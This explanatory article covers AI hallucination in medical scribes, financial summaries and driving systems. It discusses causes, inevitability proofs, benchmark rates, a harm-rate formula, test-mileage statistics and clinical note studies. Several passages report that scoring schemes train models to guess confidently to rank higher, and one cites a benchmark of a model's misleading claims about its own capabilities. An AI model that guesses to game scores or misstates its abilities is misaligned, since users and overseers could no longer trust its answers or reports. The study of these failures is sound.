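# Hallucination in AI systems in healthcare, finance and autonomous vehicles: why reliability requirements differ by sector

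## What is a hallucination in a medical note, a bank report and a car?

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is output that a system presents as fact although its input or the world does not support it. The term became common with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large collections of text and write new text in reply to a request, called a prompt. It now applies to generative models of every kind, which produce new text, images, audio or sequences of actions rather than a single score or label. Clinics use such models to draft notes, banks use them to summarise documents, and some developers of automated vehicles use them to interpret camera images. The same sort of error may take a few seconds to correct in one of these settings and kill someone in another, so an error rate that is acceptable for one use may be far too high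 for another.

The term "hallucination" is a loose metaphor. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the error differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience. In one example, they asked a state-of-the-art model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Contradiction, addition and omission

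In all three settings, a hallucination is invented content that takes the form of a correct output, with nothing to mark it as invented. An ambient scribe, software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note, might list type 2 diabetes in a patient's history when nobody mentioned diabetes. A model summarising a company's annual filing for a bank analyst might give a revenue figure for a division that the filing does not report separately. A car's vision system might report a pedestrian on an empty crossing, causing the car to brake.

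An output can also go wrong by contradicting its source, or by leaving something out. The cases below are invented, but ordinary.

| Output | Contradicts the source | Adds what the source does not support | Omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation note | The patient says 5 mg, the note reads 50 mg | A diagnosis nobody made | An allergy the patient mentioned |
| Summary of a filing | The filing reports a loss, the summary a profit | A revenue figure that is not in the filing | A warning about the company's debts |
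| Account of a road scene | A parked van appears as a moving one | A pedestrian who is not there | A cyclist in plain view |

Contradictions and unsupported additions are both hallucinations. Researchers, including Kalai and colleagues, often divide hallucinations slightly differently, into *intrinsic* ones, which contradict the prompt, and *extrinsic* ones, which contradict the training data or external reality. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the intrinsic kind by asking DeepSeek-V3 to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The word in the prompt has one D, but the model answered "2" or "3" in ten independent trials.

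What counts as support depends on the task. A summary has to be supported by the document it summarises, and an answer to an open question by facts about the world. If the patient in the example does have diabetes, the scribe's entry is true but still a hallucination, because nothing in the conversation it was recording supported it.

Omissions are a different error from hallucinations and need to be counted separately. To find hallucinations, a reviewer checks whether the source supports each statement in the output. To find omissions, the reviewer has to go through the source and decide what was important enough to include, which leaves more room for disagreement. A system that writes less also has fewer chances to invent something and more chances to leave something out, and a study that adds the two counts together hides this trade-off.

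### One phantom pedestrian, two names

An older type of object detector takes a camera frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Engineers test it on frames in which people have marked the real objects. If a box doesn't contain the object named on its label, they call it a false detection, or false positive, and they had a name for this error long before anyone spoke of hallucination. They call a real pedestrian without a box a miss.

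A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text or, in some driving systems, planned movements. When it describes something that the image does not show, researchers call this object hallucination. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a description inconsistent with the target image. The paper also notes that computer methods have always made errors and that people tend to say "hallucinate" when the method is deep learning, so part of the difference between an error and a hallucination is only vocabulary.

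A detector's false box and a false sentence do differ in some ways. Engineers can raise the score that a box must reach, which removes some false detections but causes more misses. A sentence such as "a woman is about to cross from the left" has no single score of that kind, and it includes details that a labelled box never had, here a direction and an intention. But if the car brakes for either error, the driver behind has to brake just as hard, which is a good reason to count both as hallucinations.

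### The definition proposed for medical devices

Granstedt and colleagues work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Their paper is a research proposal, not an FDA rule. It defines hallucinations as plausible errors and divides them into *impactful* ones, which harm the device's performance, and *benign* ones, which have no significant effect on it. The definition excludes errors that are obvious and that a user can trace to a known artefact or a failure mode specified in advance, however much damage they do.

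Their illustration is a set of computed tomography (CT) images. One has streaks because the scanner covered only a limited range of angles, and any trained reader would recognize the streaks and their cause. Another was produced by a model that sharpened a quarter-resolution version of the scan. It looks clean, but it shows two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features that the patient does not have, which become evident only when the image is compared with a reference made from complete data. Both errors matter, but only the invented anatomy is a hallucination.

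Plausibility matters because it makes errors harder for clinicians to notice and correct. Clinicians know how conventional devices tend to fail and can compensate. For example, a radiologist who thinks that a smoothing filter has blurred a lesion can switch the filter off. The paper's example of a plausible error in text is a diagnosis wrongly inserted into a summary of a patient's record, which would convince almost anyone except a doctor who knows that patient's history well. An AI device could therefore lead to worse outcomes than a conventional one even if it makes fewer impactful errors. A benign error can also become impactful later, such as when someone bases a decision on a false entry in a record that was previously irrelevant.

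Under Granstedt and colleagues' definition, a measured hallucination rate would change with the reader, because it depends on whether an error seems plausible. They accept that the same error may fool a patient and be obvious to a doctor, and they leave the threshold to future studies. Counting unsupported statements avoids this problem, at least where the source is available, so it is better for comparing systems. Plausibility is more useful for explaining why people checking the output miss such errors.

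### Why models hallucinate

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to reproduce the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to be useful and to make fewer false statements. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, identify a cause of hallucination in each stage.

Pretraining rewards plausible continuations. Most of the time the plausible continuation is also true, but as Granstedt and colleagues put it, the likelihood of an answer may be correlated with truth without being the same thing. To say how large the gap must be, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a simpler task, which is to sort statements into valid and invalid ones. Take a pile in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and use the model as the sorter: whatever it rates as probable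 enough counts as valid. They then prove a lower bound:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − (valid answers ÷ possible wrong answers) − δ

For a birthday, the middle term is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates and only one right one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the probabilities a model assigns and how often things occur in the training text. The standard training objective tends to make δ small, so the bound depends mainly on the sorting error. A model sorts well when there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, and it seldom makes errors when writing either. Without a pattern, sorting is close to a coin toss, and the bound approaches 100%.

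Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only through repetition. Einstein's appears in thousands of texts, and models rarely get it wrong. Other people's may appear once, in an obituary. Kalai and Vempala derived a bound for such arbitrary facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the later paper extends it to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". Under the extended bound, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions, even if every sentence in the training data is true. The revenue of a small company's third-largest division is a similar kind of fact, because it too may appear only once.

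This result concerns recall, however, whereas a scribe or a summariser is given the relevant facts, so rarity in the training data is at most part of the explanation for its errors. The letter-counting failure is a closer parallel. Kalai and colleagues attribute that failure to a poor fit between the model and the task, since DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through a problem in steps before answering, counts the letters reliably. Medical images can go wrong for another reason. If the scanner did not record a detail, no later processing can recover it, and a model that sharpens the image fills the gap with patterns learned from other people's scans.

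Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average. Tuning a model to rank higher on these tests therefore trains it to guess. Of ten prominent tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

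They propose stating a penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right one earns 1, answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%. Ideally, they write, the penalty would reflect the likely real-world harm, but they consider that impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the application and its users. Their argument is about incentives and is supported by a count of tests. It convincingly explains why guessing persists, but is less convincing as a measure of how much hallucination would disappear if the scoring changed.

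### What the inevitability proofs establish

Several papers go further and claim that hallucination can never disappear. The best known, *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), defines a formal world in which the truth is a computable function that assigns the correct output to every input, and a hallucination is any mismatch between that function and the model. No model can learn all computable functions, so every model will hallucinate somewhere if people use it as a general problem solver. Proofs of this kind use a diagonal argument. They list all the models, then construct a truth that differs from the first model on one question, from the next model on another, and so on.

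The theorem is a sound reason not to expect any system to answer every question correctly. It does not establish an error rate or show whether the unavoidable errors occur on questions people actually ask. It also covers general problem solvers, whereas a scribe has one narrow job. Taken literally, its definition of hallucination counts "I don't know" as a mismatch with the truth, so the theorem does not distinguish a false diagnosis from a blank field, even though that distinction is most of what matters in a clinic.

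Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample. A program that answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. They argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, those straight out of pretraining and well calibrated to their training text. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) disputes the practical conclusion, as its title indicates, because an error that must exist somewhere may still be too rare to matter. Granstedt and colleagues go further in the other direction and write that hallucinations cannot be fully removed from methods that use neural networks. That may well be right as a forecast about the devices manufacturers will submit to the FDA, but the theorem alone does not establish it.

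One basic countermeasure is *retrieval*, in which the system searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt, so that the model can work from a text instead of from memory. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the theorem that models need such outside aids, and human intervention, because they cannot fully correct themselves. Retrieval reduces hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues point out that models still have an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing conclusive, and Granstedt and colleagues add that a search can return poor or outdated evidence.

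*Abstention* means that a system declines to answer or act when it is not confident enough. This can make the system less useful. Granstedt and colleagues describe methods that delete the doubtful parts of a model's answer, and report that high confidence in what remains often requires deleting a substantial amount. The consequences of abstaining also depend on the setting. A scribe can leave a field empty and a summary can state that the filing gives no figure, but a car at speed has no neutral option because braking, stopping and continuing all carry risks.

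### Current rates, and why they do not carry over

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures hallucination with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions in six domains, including health and business. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put its hallucination rate at 51%, against 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the October 2026 revision, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, so the 4% and the 51% are not comparable.

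For both numbers, the benchmark divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its rate is 50%, though only 20% of its responses are wrong. A model that declines nearly every question therefore gets a very low rate. In September, a small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%, but ranked far from the top for accuracy.

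The most accurate model in the October edition, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, shows the opposite pattern. It answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description suggests, the model answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, or roughly two thirds of those it did not get right. Anthropic reports a similar tradeoff for another of its models, Mythos 5.1. On factual questions without access to documents, it abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers.

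Developers' own figures need the same care. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI warns that this test selects hard cases and that its error rates do not represent ordinary use. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" with 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. This seems to be the test that the announcement elsewhere describes as covering the model's misleading claims about its own capabilities, since the threefold improvement reported there matches these figures. If so, the 4.2% does not measure errors about diagnoses or revenue.

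Even a well-made general score would not give the hallucination rate in a clinic, a bank or a car. AA-Omniscience tests recall, while a medical scribe works from a conversation and a financial summariser from a filing. A quiz of factual questions also contains no road scenes. The product around the model matters too, because its instructions, retrieval and checks change what reaches the user. Granstedt and colleagues note that language models' measured performance varies dramatically with the wording of the prompt. The rate also depends on what is counted. A quiz yields one answer per question, but a medical note may contain dozens of statements, and a driving system produces a new account of the road many times a second. A scribe with a hallucination rate of 1% per statement would therefore usually make far more errors than one with a rate of 1% per note.

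## What decides how low the error rate must be, and how is it proved?

Whether a system is safe enough to use depends on its hallucination rate, how much it produces, how many of its errors people or safeguards catch in time, and how often an uncaught error does harm. A short formula links these quantities and gives the highest error rate that a particular use can tolerate. For rare, severe harms, proving that a system stays below that rate is usually harder than calculating it.

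### From an error rate to a number of harms

If N is the number of outputs in a year and h is the hallucination rate, N × h is the number of hallucinations in a year, provided that N and h use the same unit. For example, h must be a rate per note if N counts notes, or a number of errors per hour if N counts hours of driving.

Some of these errors never take effect, because a reader or a second system corrects them first. If d is the catch rate, a share of 1 − d gets through. Many uncaught errors do no damage either. An invented detail in a patient's history may have no bearing on any later treatment, and a phantom pedestrian may appear where the car was about to stop anyway. The last factor, s, is therefore the chance that an uncaught error causes harm of a stated severity, such as an injury that needs hospital treatment. Together:

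expected harms per year = N × h × (1 − d) × s

Suppose a hospital, a bank or a regulator decides to tolerate at most H such harms a year. Rearranging the formula gives the error rate it can accept:

largest tolerable h = H ÷ (N × (1 − d) × s)

H is a judgement about acceptable risk, not a result of the calculation. The required error rate also depends on whether people set H as a yearly total or as a risk per use. A product that doubles its output has to halve its error rate to stay within a fixed yearly total, but if the limit is a fixed risk per consultation or per mile, N cancels out and the required error rate stays the same however much the product is used.

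### Three worked examples

The numbers in the table are illustrative. They are round figures for showing the arithmetic, not measurements of any product.

| | Consultation notes | Figures taken from filings | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs a year (N) | 1 million notes | 1 million figures | 1 million hours |
| Hallucination rate (h) | 2% of notes | 2% of figures | 0.01 per hour |
| Hallucinations a year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
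| Catch rate (d) | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Uncaught hallucinations | 2,000 | 200 | 10 |
| Chance that an uncaught one does harm (s) | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Expected harms a year | 20 patients harmed | 2 financial losses | 1 crash |

The clinic's and the bank's models hallucinate at the same rate. The bank has a tenth of the harms only because its check catches more of the errors, which is plausible because software can compare an extracted figure with the filing. The clinic could also reduce its harms to 2 by raising its catch rate to 99% or by using a model that hallucinates in 0.2% of notes.

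The car makes an error every 100 hours but crashes once in a million hours because a second system catches 999 of every 1,000 errors. Without that check, keeping the same crash rate would require an error rate of h = 1 ÷ (1,000,000 × 1 × 0.1), or 0.00001 errors an hour, which is one error in about eleven years of continuous driving.

The more errors a check catches, the more a small mistake in estimating its catch rate changes the expected harm in proportion. If the clinic's catch rate is really 89% rather than 90%, harms rise from 20 to 22. If the bank's is 98% rather than 99%, losses double. If the car's is 99% rather than 99.9%, there are ten crashes instead of one. A rough estimate of the catch rate is therefore good enough for a clinic but not for a car developer.

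### What the formula leaves out

Twenty harmed patients could mean twenty rashes or twenty deaths. Because s refers to one stated severity, a full account needs a separate calculation for each severity and a way to weigh the results against one another. Reversibility also matters, since a bank can correct a figure and compensate a client, but a death is permanent. Each sector accounts for these differences in its own way. The FDA uses a risk grid, bank supervisors consider a model's materiality, and car makers assign integrity levels that reflect severity, exposure and controllability (Salako and Muhammad, 2026, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*).

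The formula also has no term for time, so d must count only the errors caught in time to prevent harm. A draft note can wait for a doctor's signature, and days may pass before anyone acts on it. But a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 27 metres during a correction that takes two seconds. A person reviewing the video afterwards might find nearly every error without preventing any crashes.

Errors also cluster, which the formula doesn't show because it gives only an average. The average is the same whether twenty harms occur in twenty clinics over a year or in one hospital on the afternoon after a faulty update. Errors can also cluster in conditions where the check works poorly. Salako and Muhammad describe a common design for automated cars in which one channel proposes a movement, a monitor allows it or intervenes, and a fallback can bring the car to a minimal-risk state. Suppose 1%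 of the 10,000 driving errors in the example happen in fog, where the monitor catches only half. Fifty errors then get through in fog and about ten elsewhere, causing six crashes instead of one. A test in clear weather would still show a catch rate of 99.9%.

A monitor can also err by intervening when nothing is wrong. A needless emergency stop is itself a hazard, so it needs a separate entry in the calculation.

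Human reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as the model improves. Suppose the scribe's hallucination rate drops from 2% to 0.2%. If doctors still caught 90% of errors, harms would fall from 20 to 2. But a doctor who finds an error in one note out of 500, rather than one out of 50, may start to skim. If the catch rate falls to 50%, there would be 10 harms, so a tenfold drop in hallucinations would only halve the harms. How much real reviewers' attention falls has to be measured.

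Finally, the formula counts the harms a new system causes without subtracting those it prevents, which might include mistakes doctors make in their own notes and crashes by human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report on how many test miles automated cars would need, puts the US rate at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers averaging 25 miles per hour would have about 48 reported crashes in a million hours, or 25 million miles. One crash from hallucinations looks small beside that, although the car could also crash for other reasons.

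The choice of benchmark can change the conclusion. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that this compares new cars carrying costly sensors with traffic that includes old cars and distracted drivers, and so mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

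Waymo partly answers this by citing an insurance study in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall population of vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Waymo also estimates that automatic braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and that such crashes make up only about a quarter of the total. Automatic braking would therefore prevent about an eighth of all crashes, far less than 82%. Distraction is harder to dismiss, because nobody has good figures for how many miles attentive, sober people drive. The average driver is the right benchmark for the effect on today's roads, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful friend needs the stricter comparison with attentive, sober drivers.

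Both sides of the comparison must also count the same events. People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. The gap is wider for minor crashes, because people report a smaller share of them, while operators must report even slight contact. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, examined 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles and estimated that an ordinary person would have reported 22% of them, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

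### The rule of three

Once there is a target, someone has to show that the system meets it. The simplest evidence is a run of tests without a failure. Suppose each trial has the same chance p of failing, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of n clean trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

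(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 300 trials without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%, and after 30,000 it is 0.01%. Lowering the target tenfold therefore takes ten times as much testing.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that the 95% means a test of that length would finish without a failure at most 5% of the time if the true failure rate were above the bound. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, which would also depend on what one had reason to believe before the test.

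Good systems can also fail this test. A system whose true error rate is exactly at the bound has a 5% chance of completing the trials without a failure. That chance rises to 22% if the rate is half the bound and 74% if it is a tenth of the bound. The claim can still be shown after a single failure, but the upper bound rises from about 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, so showing a rate below 1% takes roughly 475 trials instead of 300.

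In the three worked examples, the rate to prove is the rate of uncaught errors, h × (1 − d). For notes it is 0.2%, which requires 1,500 notes with no hallucinations left after review. For extracted figures it is 0.02%, which requires 15,000 figures with no uncaught errors. For driving it is 0.00001 per hour, which requires 300,000 hours with no uncaught errors. A careful hospital could complete the test for notes in a few weeks, while 100 cars driving day and night would need about four months to complete the driving test.

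Testing the model and its monitor separately takes as much driving as testing them together. To support a catch rate of 99.9%, the monitor has to catch 3,000 errors without missing one, and a car that makes 0.01 errors an hour needs 300,000 hours to produce them. Developers can save time only by creating errors deliberately, in simulation or by planting them. How far the result can be trusted then depends on how closely those errors resemble natural ones.

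The catch rate is also hard to measure in real driving. As Salako and Muhammad point out, a safe outcome after the monitor brakes does not prove that braking was necessary. Assessors have to work out what would have happened without braking, usually with a simulation that may be wrong. The records may also be too coarse. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log records only "four failures", an assessor cannot tell how many were missed dangers. The two researchers find that even methods that look cautious can produce dangerously optimistic claims from such records.

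### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths. US road crashes killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Treating each mile as a trial, they calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

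A test with no failures is the easiest case. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate to within 20%, and how far to show that it was 20% lower than that of human drivers. The amount of driving in the last row of the table gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
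|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, after a clean run | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Small improvements take a huge amount of driving to prove. If automated cars reduced deaths by only 5%, proving it would take 215 billion miles. The benchmark also changes: the US fatality rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock attribute much of the decline to better vehicle designs.

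The calculations for the lower two rows use a normal approximation, which replaces the exact distribution of rare events with a bell curve. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and others for this, because the approximation is inaccurate when crashes are few. This doesn't affect the 11-billion-mile figure much, since about 99 deaths would be expected over that distance, but it does matter for cars that are much safer than human drivers. For an 80% reduction in deaths, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 177 million miles, which cannot be right, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million. Proving a slight improvement therefore takes billions of miles, but a large one could become clear within several hundred million.

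Fleets can now cover such distances. Waymo's fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At its stated pace of more than 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in early July.

People did die in crashes during those miles, however. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes a San Francisco collision that involved an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles and killed one person, and an Arizona crash in which a motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo. The company's cars did not appear to be at fault in either. If both deaths count, the 95% upper bound on the death rate over 271.3 million miles is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the 2013 national rate.

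That comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect. A national death rate counts each death once, over the miles of all vehicles, while a fleet's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, even if another driver caused it. Leaving out crashes that Waymo did not cause would unfairly favor Waymo unless the human figure left out such crashes too. A proper benchmark would be the rate at which human-driven vehicles are involved in fatal crashes on similar streets.

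Waymo considers its mileage too small to test fatalities separately. It combines deaths with serious injuries and reports 95% fewer such crashes, about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. This is strong evidence about serious harm in the cities where Waymo operates. Applying it to deaths alone assumes that deaths fall by roughly the same proportion as serious injuries, which is plausible but unproven.

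### When the test does not match the use

A test result applies only to the mix of situations tested. Suppose an AI scribe hallucinates in 0.1% of simple consultations and 5% of complicated ones. If 2% of the test consultations are complicated, the overall rate is about 0.2%. If a hospital then uses the same scribe on a ward where 20% are complicated, the rate is about 1.1%, more than five times as high. A larger test with the original mix would estimate the 0.2% rate more precisely, but it would still not give the rate for that ward.

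Robotaxi data cover a limited range of driving conditions. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that the available figures come from controlled environments with mild weather. Waymo acknowledges that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, and its benchmark for human drivers leaves out freeways. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it lacks the mileage data to adjust for the time of day, even though crash rates are generally higher late at night.

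Performance can differ considerably between cities. ConsumerAffairs reports that in the IIHS study, Waymo cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. This variation makes it risky to apply the pooled percentage to a fifth city. It does not prove that the software performs worse in San Francisco, because the differences also depend on the human drivers in each city.

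Repeated tests can also add less information than the same number of independent tests. Suppose 300 error-free notes come in 30 batches of ten, and the notes in each batch come from near-identical consultations, so they would succeed or fail together. That gives only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 10% rather than 1%. Successive miles in the same traffic on the same road pose a similar problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how an assessor who doubts that successive miles are independent can still draw cautious conclusions from them.

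### Why an update weakens earlier evidence

The rule of three also assumes that the system stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only if developers perform it on the same version of the software. Zhao and colleagues treat thoroughly retraining a component, or moving to another country, as a change that can alter the failure rate.

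Applied strictly, this makes some claims almost impossible to prove. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet needs about 69 weeks to drive 275 million miles, so its developer would have to leave the software unchanged for 16 months. No sensible developer would leave known faults unfixed for that long. Hospitals face the same problem. If an AI scribe has produced 30,000 clean notes and the vendor then replaces the model, the next 300 clean notes establish an upper bound of 1% on the new model's error rate, not the 1 in 10,000 established for the old one.

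Waymo pools the miles driven on all its software releases, because splitting them by release would leave too few for statistical comparisons. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the fleet's overall effect on safety, but it gives little information about any single release, including the newest. According to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo's reported crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Changes in software, routes and reporting may all have contributed. If each release is safer than the last, the pooled rate understates the safety of the current one.

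Pooled crash data can hide a bad release. Suppose a fleet has driven 250 million miles, and a new version doubles its rate of injury crashes over the next 10 million. The pooled rate rises by less than 4%. Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, also criticizes aggregate dashboards, arguing in Infobae that they can serve as public relations material that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents. Waymo says it assesses each new release separately before approving it, with methods that do not depend on the pooled crash record.

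Evidence gathered before an update can still be useful afterward. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a stop, might keep the overall failure rate roughly constant while the machine-learning parts change. If the subsystem does not use machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional means. They then have to prove that the subsystem is reliable rather than the model, and this works only if the subsystem is independent of the model's failures.

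Their statistical method also lets an assessor count evidence from before the road test. The assessor states how confident they are that the car already meets an engineering goal, such as a fatality rate one hundredth of the US average. The calculation then uses the least favourable distribution of failure rates consistent with that confidence. If the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets this example goal, it must drive about 69 million miles without a death to establish with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as the US average. The required distance rises to about 273 million miles if the assessor's prior confidence is 50%, and to about 476 million if it is 10%.

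Strong prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the driving required, but the 90% figure itself needs evidence. Zhao and colleagues propose basing it on how many similar systems, after similar verification, proved safe in long use. For new kinds of machine learning, that record may be short or missing, and a developer's optimism cannot replace it.

Salako and Muhammad review later work that extends this approach to systems that keep changing. One method starts with a small deployment and uses its safe operation to justify a claim about a limited further period, so developers don't have to prove a lifetime failure rate before deploying the first car. Other methods apply evidence from the old version to the new one, assuming that the update is an improvement. That assumption is easier to defend for a small repair than for a retrained model, whose behaviour may change on inputs its developers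 did not intend to affect.

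## How often do medical systems hallucinate, and what reaches the patient?

Published hallucination rates for medical systems range from 1.47% of sentences in one study to more than 80% of test cases in another. Much of this gap comes from differences in what the researchers counted and how hard they made the test. Each study shows the errors of one kind of system, but none of these rates measures harm to patients.

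### Notes drafted from consultations

The most detailed count comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had a June 2023 version of GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, changing the prompt or the sequence of steps each time. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript and marked any the transcript did not support. They also searched the transcript for clinically relevant statements missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

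Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. The reviewers classed 84 of these as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so there were about 0.42 hallucinations per note and about one major hallucination for every five notes.

Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 30% were negations, in which the note contradicted something clinically relevant from the consultation. Major hallucinations appeared most often in the plan, which sets out the next steps for colleagues and the patient.

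The reviewers also found that the notes left out 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45%), and they classed 286 of these omissions as major. The hallucination and omission percentages have different denominators, so the counts are easier to compare. There were about nine omissions for every hallucination. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission (44% against 17%), and conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That is true of a single error, but over all 450 notes major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one, so a clinic that checked only for invented content would miss most of the serious errors.

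The 1.47% is an average over very different set-ups. The table gives the number of errors in 25 notes for four of them.

| Set-up | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Model first extracts a list of facts, then writes the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Structured prompt with stricter style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Output in fixed fields for a record system, after several revisions | 2 | 0 | 54 |

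Extracting the facts first produced 54 hallucinations, major and minor, in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the study's total, even though this step was meant to organise the clinical details more precisely. The average also includes a batch of notes that clinicians wrote by hand and another in which the model had to correct a note that already contained errors, so it is not the hallucination rate of any product a clinic could buy.

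The best set-ups look very good, but 25 notes is a small sample. Finding a major hallucination in one of 25 notes is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate of up to about 18% of notes. The researchers also revised their prompts after seeing the errors and retested them on the same material, which tends to make the final version look better than it is. Testing on new consultations would be fairer.

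Asgari and colleagues suggest that careful engineering can bring error rates below those of human doctors. They take the human rate from an earlier study, which found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. Their own batch of notes written by doctors is a better comparison, because reviewers judged it by the same definitions as the model's notes. The doctors' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions. The hallucination result is some evidence that the model was no worse than doctors at recording only what was said in the conversation, though it comes from one small batch.

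All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a scribe vendor, and the first two prompts they tested came from its product. They published their prompts and used public transcripts, so others can repeat the work, but until someone does, the low rates at the end of the study come only from a vendor's tests of its own methods.

### Twenty approved scribes in Ontario

A government test of commercial scribes gave less reassuring results. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, approved 20 vendors to sell ambient scribes to healthcare providers. During the selection, it sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings of consultations, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario examined their comments and found inaccuracies in the notes from all 20 approved vendors (*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, 2026).

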